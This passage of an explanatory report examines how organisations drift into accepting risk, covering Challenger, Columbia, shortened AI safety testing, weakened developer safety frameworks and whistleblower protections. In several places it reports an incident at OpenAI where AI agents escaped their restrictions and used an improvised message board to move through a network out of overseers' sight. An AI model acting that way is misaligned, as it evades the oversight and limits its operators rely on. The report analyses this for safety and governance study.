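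Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe. Some of the engineers who objected that evening had helped classify the erosion as acceptable in earlier reviews. Losing a shuttle would also have harmed NASA much more than another day's delay, so a deliberate gamble would have made little sense.

Both explanations can be partly right. Years of accepting seal damage explain why it no longer stopped flights, and the wish to please a customer may explain why Thiokol's managers gave way that evening. But the explanations suggest different remedies. Replacing the managers could help if a few of them had gambled, but if ordinary procedures had led them to a false belief, their successors could make the same mistake.

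### Columbia

Seventeen years after the Challenger disaster, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during its launch in January 2003 and damaged the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing when the shuttle returned to Earth on 1 February, and seven more astronauts died.

NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam in this way, but it had done so on 65 of the 79 flights for which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found usable pictures. Managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. After foam dented part of a booster in October 2002, NASA kept flying while staff studied the cause. It was also trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a section of the International Space Station. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The board found that the engineers had to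 prove the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986.

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joints, and they did not cause another accident. It also set up a new safety office, but the board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money and influence. Vaughan helped with the board's report, so its agreement with her theory is not independent support. But the long record of foam loss and the refused requests for pictures are evidence that does not depend on her theory.

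### Rasmussen's safety boundary

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a model of how an organisation can drift towards an accident without anyone deciding to take more risk. He pictured the way people work as a point that moves inside three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

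Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways of working to avoid an unmanageable workload. Both changes tend to push the organisation towards the boundary of safe operation. People notice a budget overrun or an exhausting week, but they usually get no signal as they approach the safety boundary. Backup defences can make that boundary even harder to see, because people can neglect one defence without consequence as long as the others work. How much neglect is safe in one department also depends on what other departments have neglected.

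Uber's test-car programme fits this model. Uber saved money by using one operator per car instead of two, and saved effort by leaving the camera recordings unwatched. For months neither change appeared to do any harm.

AI developers face the same pressures. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring introduced after the Hugging Face incident adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. A team that switched it off would free up that computing immediately and might see no harm for a long time.

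Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns would push people back from the boundary only while the campaigns lasted. He preferred to make the boundary visible and help staff learn to recognise it. But his model, like Szymberski's curve, has no units, so organisations cannot use it to measure how close they are to an accident.

### How little a clean record proves

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Suppose that each flight had the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and that the result of one flight did not affect the next. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would then be (1 − *p*)^24. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a run only 5% likely:

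*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The 24 safe flights could not rule out a risk as high as about 12% per flight, though the actual risk may have been lower.

| Safe trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the risk per trial |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 87 (the flights between Challenger and Columbia) | 3.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Flight experience alone could have supported the managers' figure only after about 300,000 safe flights. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. At that rate, a run of 24 safe flights, like the one before Challenger, would happen about 70% of the time.

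Even the 12% bound assumes that the flights were alike, but only four had joints colder than 65°F, and for four safe flights the bound is 53%. No flight had been as cold as the launch planned for the next morning. Seals had also been damaged on at least seven flights, and that damage was better evidence about the danger than the 24 safe landings were.

Organisations have evidence besides their past record, such as laboratory tests and an understanding of how a part works. Good evidence of this kind can justify a much lower estimate of risk. But then the safety case should depend on that evidence, and people should be able to say what would change their minds.

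### Why AI releases are even harder to compare

An AI developer's models differ in size, training and abilities. If a developer had released ten models without a serious accident, the 95% upper bound on the risk of one would be 26% per release, assuming that the models were alike. If the eleventh can break into computer networks and the first ten could not, the earlier releases provide almost no evidence about that risk. Relying on them would be similar to Boeing's mistake of treating a subsystem's record in a military tanker as evidence for the 737 MAX.

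Developers do collect far more data once people start using a model. If a million similar conversations pass without a particular kind of harm, the same formula gives an upper bound of about three in a million. This is useful evidence about common faults, but a billion conversations could still include 3,000 harmful ones. The calculation also assumes that staff would notice the harm, and it reveals little about failures that happen only in unusual circumstances.

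Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and asking for new evidence of safety with each more capable generation. They also recommend releasing models in stages, with evidence of safety required at each stage. A developer that goes ahead with the next stage unless someone proves the model is dangerous is following the same rule NASA did.

### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them

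Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind past accidents are already at work in AI development. Some of their evidence is well documented, but their claim that it amounts to normalisation depends largely on an analogy.

| Mechanism | How it works | What is documented in AI | What depends on analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Deadlines and competition make safety work look like an obstacle | Companies and governments compete to lead in AI | The burden of proof has moved as it did at NASA |
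| False assurance from prior success | People treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Models can pass standard tests and still behave in worrying ways | Each uneventful release lowers the standard for the next |
| Structural secrecy | The division of work keeps information from people who could act on it | Safety researchers have resigned and said that their employers put products first | Reporting lines kept their concerns from decision-makers |
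| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee | Developers write and enforce many of their own safety rules | Oversight has weakened over time |

The evidence cited for production pressure is mainly theoretical and historical work on technological races. That work explains why a developer might cut corners, but it doesn't show that a deadline changed a particular decision. Resignations are more direct evidence because the people who resigned worked at the companies. But people who leave in protest may disagree with colleagues who stay, and a company can hear an objection and reject it for good reasons.

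"Erosion" is also a misleading word for AI. Aviation regulators had independence to lose, whereas Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI oversight as "embryonic", so governments would need to build it for the first time.

They also use OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as evidence of false assurance. The incident shows that agents could escape, but not that staff had relied on earlier successes. Axios, however, reports that a team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents using such a board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. This may have been normalisation if they had come to see such behaviour as ordinary, but if nobody had told them what happened in May, structural secrecy is a better explanation.

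Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which suggests that normalisation is not limited to NASA. But researchers are likely to study normalisation in places where they expect to find it, so the review does not establish how common it is. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with normalisation but does not prove it. They also accept that AI developers are more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

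### Less time for testing

If production pressure affects AI safety, it should show in how much time developers allow for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly (2025) reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some worrying capabilities only after two months. One person testing OpenAI's o3 model called the change "reckless". OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and tests of nearly final models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

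Published testing times have not fallen steadily since then. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
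| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these evaluations lasted the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate for most serious risks. The list omits evaluations with no published length, so it may not be typical. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also report that evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say access has improved somewhat recently, and explain that longer evaluations take up developers' staff time and can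 interfere with release schedules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, finds that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

In July 2026, some testers still reported having days for testing when they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Many also shared a connection to the model that limited how many questions they could ask, which further reduced how much they could test. Developers give access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers therefore have to stay on good terms with them.

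Automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks, so shorter testing is not always worse. How a shorter schedule affects decisions matters more than the number of days. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop suitable experiments, but Anthropic still released the model.

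Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testing campaigns had confirmed that they did. It may have had enough evidence of its own, but it released the model without the independent evidence it had sought.

### Changes to safety frameworks

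Many frontier AI developers publish safety policies that specify which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 such policies in December 2025, eight of which set conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that four of those eight developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute is an advocacy group, and its panel of seven experts judged evidence available up to early June 2026.

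OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The first change is partly one of labels, because the old framework rated the risk left after safeguards and the new one rates a model's abilities before safeguards are applied. The second is more significant because it lets a competitor's behaviour affect OpenAI's standard. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

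Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The change came in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe as the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

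The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a fuller argument. If one developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. This could be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

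The revision also added some safeguards. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some circumstances, and it says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

### Telling learning from drift

An organisation should sometimes relax a safety rule. Early AI frameworks were partly guesses, and better evidence may show that a rule was too strict or measured the wrong thing. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at what prompts each revision. Revisions that follow competitive events rather than new information about safety, and that make the rules more permissive over time, would suggest that the developer is drifting rather than learning.

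The revisions so far point in both directions. Anthropic keeps a public log of its own revisions, which includes the rewrite and several smaller changes (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Change | Circumstances or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic extends the interval between evaluations from three months to six | It had finished a round three days late and wanted to avoid rushed tests |
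| April 2025 | OpenAI allows for adjustments if a rival releases a similarly risky model | It wanted a sharper focus and clearer guidance |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard | It first applied that standard to a model in the same month |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause on its own | Unclear test results, slow governments and competition |
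| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | It formalised the trust's role |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and tightens monitoring | The Hugging Face incident and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model |

After missing a deadline, Anthropic doubled the time allowed in October 2024. This looks like drift, but the extra time may have led to better evaluations, because rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities. To tell drift from improvement, researchers would need to compare the quality of the tests before and after the change. The narrower security standard of May 2025, which Anthropic called a minor revision, is more worrying because the company changed the requirement just as it had to meet it.

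OpenAI's response in August 2026 is the best evidence of learning. It paused training, including two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models intended for release, and delayed its new model, Astra. These costly delays followed information about safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its whole safety framework, because models were approaching limits it had mostly drawn up in 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a large paused training run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI itself judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

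The timing of revisions is limited evidence because AI companies release models so often that almost any change will come soon after a competitor's launch. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people to rate each revision as stricter or looser without knowing when it happened, then comparing the ratings with a list of incidents and launches. Developers could help by stating in advance what evidence would justify relaxing a rule, unlike NASA's engineers, who worked out how much erosion was acceptable only after they had found some.

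Standards can slip again after they are tightened. NASA became stricter after the Challenger accident, then grew lax again during 87 safe flights. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after serious alerts would be harder to follow after a year of false alarms, with a competitor about to release a better model.

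## How warnings are raised, passed on or suppressed

Staff at both NASA and OpenAI saw signs of danger before things went wrong. A warning prevents harm only if someone notices a problem, mentions it, and gets the message to a person with the power to act, who then takes it seriously. It can fail at any of these steps. Sandra Palmen's memo about Dutch childcare benefits reached her superiors and went no further. At OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident of 5 July 2026 did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

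### Where warnings stop

People who notice a problem are often afraid to mention it, and they fear more than dismissal. At the National Academies workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. An engineer who reports a strange test result will look foolish if it turns out to be harmless, and may have nothing to show for the report if it prevents an accident.

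Low status can weaken a warning even when nobody is afraid. Melissa Valentine of Stanford University told the same workshop about data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others on their team. They had to compromise on analytical methods they thought important.

Divisions between departments stop other warnings. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that technology companies reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff kept losing the contacts they relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried.

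Some managers also expect anyone who raises a problem to bring a solution. Kroll and colleagues count hostility to problems without immediate solutions as part of a "no bad news" culture. The expectation can discourage idle complaints, but the person who notices a hazard often cannot remove it. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had no joint that would work better in the cold and could only suggest waiting.

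Kroll and colleagues also mention that the chief operating officer of Meta, which owns Instagram, named her conference room "Only Good News". The name is weak evidence of how she treated bad news. Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave more direct evidence when she testified that Meta's own researchers had found that Instagram harmed the mental health of teenage girls, and that the company systematically ignored their findings.

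Speaking up is often not enough to prevent an accident. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed cockpit recordings from 172 air accidents and found that crew members had voiced concern in all but two. The recordings come only from flights that ended in accidents, so they cannot show how often a warning prevented one.

### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

A 1996 study by Edmondson found more recorded drug errors in better-led hospital units. She had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors.

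According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the paper, Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units in two American teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit, a response rate of 55%.

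Edmondson then compared the units' rankings. Units with higher error rates tended to rank higher on how well staff thought the nurse manager coached them (a correlation of 0.74) and how well staff thought their unit performed (0.76).

Edmondson proposed that good managers made staff more willing to report mistakes, since such managers seemed unlikely to cause them. If one unit makes 20 errors and detects 16, while another makes 30 and detects 6, the second has the better record even though it is more dangerous.

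Several results support this explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that investigators also found in patients' charts. Harmful drug reactions that did not involve human error showed no relationship with leadership. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit that was clearly out of place.

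However, with only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated more weakly with the error rate, at 0.55, which was not significant by the study's standard. Edmondson also acknowledged that the data could not separate the errors people made from those they detected, so the study does not show whether the open units were safer.

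Units in the same hospital differed greatly in how they treated mistakes. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in a punitive unit said she was made to feel like a naughty two-year-old after a mistake, while managers in open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson concluded that openness depends on the small group people work in. An AI company could therefore have good average results in a staff survey and still have one team, perhaps the one testing its most dangerous model, where nobody admits to a mistake.

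### Psychological safety in teams

Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that a member can raise a problem without being punished or humiliated. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, developed a way to measure it and tested whether it helped teams learn. Psychological safety does not require people to be nice to each other or lower their standards. A close-knit team may have less of it if members avoid disagreement to protect their friendships.

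The study took place at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. After interviews and observation, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, and managers outside each team rated how well it learned and performed. Learning included asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors.

Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in how much teams said they learned, and 35% of the variation in outside managers' ratings, according to Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. The second figure is the better guide because the first compares two sets of answers from the same people, and someone who is happy at work may rate everything highly. The managers also gave higher performance ratings to teams that learned more.

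The interviews gave examples of how teams with different scores behaved. Members of a team that stained furniture thanked colleagues who pointed out drips. They also asked outsiders to look at a part without telling them what was worrying the team. In a publications team with a low score, a member said the leader did not want to know when things were going badly.

Edmondson surveyed one company at one point in time, so the study cannot show that psychological safety caused the learning. Teams may instead come to feel safe because they already learn well. She also measured learning and performance in making furniture, not accidents.

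### When few reports are a bad sign

The number of incident reports can fall because there are fewer incidents or because people stop reporting them, but managers often treat a fall as good news. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can unintentionally encourage them not to report. If a whole team loses its bonus when one member reports an injury, the others have a reason to discourage the report. The technology company that paid employees who had reported a possible failure before it happened gave them the opposite incentive.

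Measurement can also change how people work. At the same workshop, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described surgical trainees who knew that an AI system was recording their mistakes. They became so afraid of making one that they behaved unnaturally, which made the training less effective.

Ali and colleagues met a director at a large technology company who said he had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch or needed to consult the company's fairness team. He said such issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

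To interpret a low count of reported problems, an organisation needs a second count that does not depend on people volunteering information. Edmondson used patients' charts for this. An AI developer could have reviewers check a random sample of its agents' logs and compare their findings with staff reports. If the reviewers found 40 escapes from restrictions and staff had reported two, the low count would mostly be due to staff not noticing escapes or not reporting them.

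### Confidential reporting in aviation

The aviation industry has spent half a century trying to get people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly crashed in the same way on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

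The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme for reporting safety problems in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job of receiving reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have since sent it more than two million reports.

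NASA's analysts read each report and sometimes call the person who sent it. They then remove names and other identifying details, though this protection has limits. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| A pilot reports an honest mistake | NASA removes the pilot's name, and the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone |
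| The FAA learns of the mistake in another way | It can record a violation, but waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within 10 days and has no other violation in the past five years |
| The pilot broke a rule deliberately or was not competent to fly | The FAA can impose the penalty |
| The report concerns a crime or an accident | NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached |

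The waiver gives people a selfish reason to report, which is one of the system's strengths. It also skews the reports towards events people fear being penalised for. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the database to work out how often a problem occurs.

There is good evidence that people report more when they are protected. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before a 2001 law protected those who reported and kept their names confidential. They filed more than 900 in the first year under the law. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

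It is harder to show that the extra reports prevent accidents. Since 1976, flying has become far safer, but airlines have also introduced better aircraft, simulators and ground-warning systems. The best evidence comes from cases where someone corrected a specific hazard, such as a confusing chart, after a report.

### Just culture

Aviation's rules distinguish honest mistakes from misconduct. In what James Reason called a "just culture", staff trust that they can report errors safely, and they also know what behaviour is unacceptable. European aviation law adopted the idea in 2014. The law protects actions in keeping with a person's training and experience, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

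The safety consultant David Marx divides behaviour into three kinds. An employee who makes an error needs support and perhaps a better-designed task. One who takes a shortcut without realising the danger needs coaching. One who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk may deserve punishment. James Reason suggested asking whether an equally qualified colleague might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual will probably not prevent a repeat.

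Outcome bias makes these judgements difficult after an accident. Managers can reduce the problem by agreeing on the categories in advance and asking people who do the job to help apply them.

A just culture also requires managers to look beyond the person at fault. Watching television while supervising a test car is hard to defend as an honest mistake. But Uber's supervisors rarely checked the recordings of their operators, and punishing one operator would not have fixed that.

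### What happens when technology workers raise concerns

AI developers have no industry-wide reporting system like aviation's, so staff usually take their concerns to a manager. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what happened after they raised concerns. They surveyed 115 people in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. Many worked on ordinary software, and all had chosen to take part, so the results do not show how common any experience is.

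The success of people who raised concerns depended largely on how much of the business they were questioning. An engineer who noticed a possible fault in safety simulations for construction cranes got an enthusiastic response. An investigation traced the fault to a data-entry error, and fixing it helped everyone. The same engineer also objected to rounding the coordinates of houses in an insurance system, because some owners could wrongly lose their chance of flood cover. He proposed marking borderline cases for a further check, but the client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

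Some managers agreed with a concern and still did nothing. One accepted that an app should not track employees away from their workplace but rejected the fix as too much work. Some engineers got their way by giving a reason other than their real concern. A researcher worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to drop a facial-identification project by saying that the team was too short-staffed to complete it. However, the managers learned nothing about the danger and might revive the project once they had more staff.

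Threatening to resign worked for some people. A worker on hospital software refused to take part in a rushed update that he thought would endanger patients, and management reconsidered. But when one contractor turned down work on principle, the company hired someone else. People without savings, or whose visas depended on their jobs, had much less freedom to refuse.

Widder and colleagues also found that trust and easy access to executives helped some people speak up, while others found it harder to object because their boss was friendly. One interviewee said that working remotely helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

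People in official ethics roles face these obstacles too. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The ethics staff generally found colleagues agreeable but had little power to delay a product. One said that no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were hardest to make.

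Managers also wanted warnings to be backed by numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that a harmful feature would cost more money than restricting it, and he never saw anyone find such proof. Widder argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) that common AI ethics practices favour quantified evidence and push aside what people know from experience. GPT-4o's testers were at the same disadvantage when they had only a feeling that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

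Many developers may never raise a concern. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedoms. Survey answers may differ from what people do at work, but the results suggest that managers should not assume that developers who comply also agree.

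### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign although nearly $2 million was at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

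After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so. It released most former employees from the agreements. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and former employees could not have known that it wouldn't.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticising the company over risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

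The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, which might be dangerous without being illegal.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep many things secret. A stolen description of how a model works could help a competitor or a hostile government, and a detailed report on a weakness in its safeguards could help criminals exploit it. Some safety tests produce information about biological weapons or hacking that nobody should publish. Staff may also discuss risks more freely if they don't expect unfinished analysis to appear in the newspapers. An employee who sees only part of the evidence can also be wrong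 about a risk.

The open letter's signatories accepted some of this. They wanted companies to allow criticism while protecting trade secrets, and they defended public disclosure only until there was an adequate way to report concerns confidentially. An agreement that protects technical details is also very different from one that forbids any criticism for life.

Most of the companies' reasons for withholding information apply much less to telling a regulator that can keep a secret than to telling the public. American law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowers may be especially valuable in AI because trade secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the systems.

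### Legal protection in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

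The law partly closes the gap that the California report identified by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who reports a breach is now reporting a possible violation of the law.

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof matters because companies and employees often give different reasons for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that the decision was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell who is right,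 but her former colleagues may still conclude that objecting is risky. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece from October 2026, cited more recent dismissals at OpenAI as evidence against self-regulation.

The main weakness of SB 53 is that it covers few people. Its special protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer in another department who reports a broken law can still rely on California's general whistleblower rules. But protection is much less certain for an engineer who sees a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, or for a contractor who sees the same danger. Singer,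 Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. People can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office through an encrypted inbox. At first the channel offered confidentiality but not full legal protection, because the EU's whistleblower rules were not due to cover the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Those rules protect a wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors and former employees.

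Reporting can be unsafe and difficult even for people who have a legal right to do it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers in several industries. Between 43% and 57% suffered career damage, depending on how the researchers counted, and four of the 30 received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously. The whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies over time. The sample leaves out people who were too afraid to report, and it probably underrepresents cases that a manager resolved quietly, because those are unlikely to become well known.

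### What companies promise their staff

The Future of Life Institute compared the whistleblowing policies of nine AI companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether people can report anonymously and how quickly they get an answer. The five highest-scoring companies were all American.

| Company | Is there a public policy? | Average score | Example of a strength | Example of a gap |
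|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 | Investigators can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter | No separate channel for complaints about senior executives |
| Google | Only a general code of conduct | 5.6 | Protects responsible disclosure to the media as a last resort | No channel run by an outside provider |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | Promises an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months | No protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies |
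| Meta | Only a code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 | Trains staff in how to report | No stated exception to non-disparagement agreements |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | Offers several ways to report | No protection specific to AI safety |

The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, scored 0.5 or less. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a low score can mean that a company's policy is undisclosed rather than bad. Google and Meta earned many of their points for details they gave the institute privately, which outsiders, including prospective employees, cannot check.

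The scores also depend on the checklist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for "speak-up culture" because the company's safety framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, though it gives little detail. Both assessments mostly measure what companies have written down, and a company's conduct can undermine a good policy. Meta obtained an emergency ruling that stops a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024.

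None of the nine companies scored any points for tracking how well its whistleblowing system works, for example by recording how many people report, how long investigations take and whether anyone suffers retaliation. None scored points for checking on whistleblowers after an investigation ends, either. Some large companies in other industries, such as Volkswagen and Siemens, publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers to ask staff about these matters in anonymous surveys.

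Whistleblowing policies are designed mainly for reporting wrongdoing. The OpenAI team that saw an agent get round its restrictions in May 2026 had no colleague to accuse and no obvious breach to report. It needed a quick, routine way to describe something odd to people running similar tests, much as a pilot can report a confusing chart to NASA. OpenAI's later escalation rules partly meet this need within the company, but a developer that sees the same behaviour in its own agents still has no confidential system for warning other developers.

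## Who is responsible for a risk and who can stop a release

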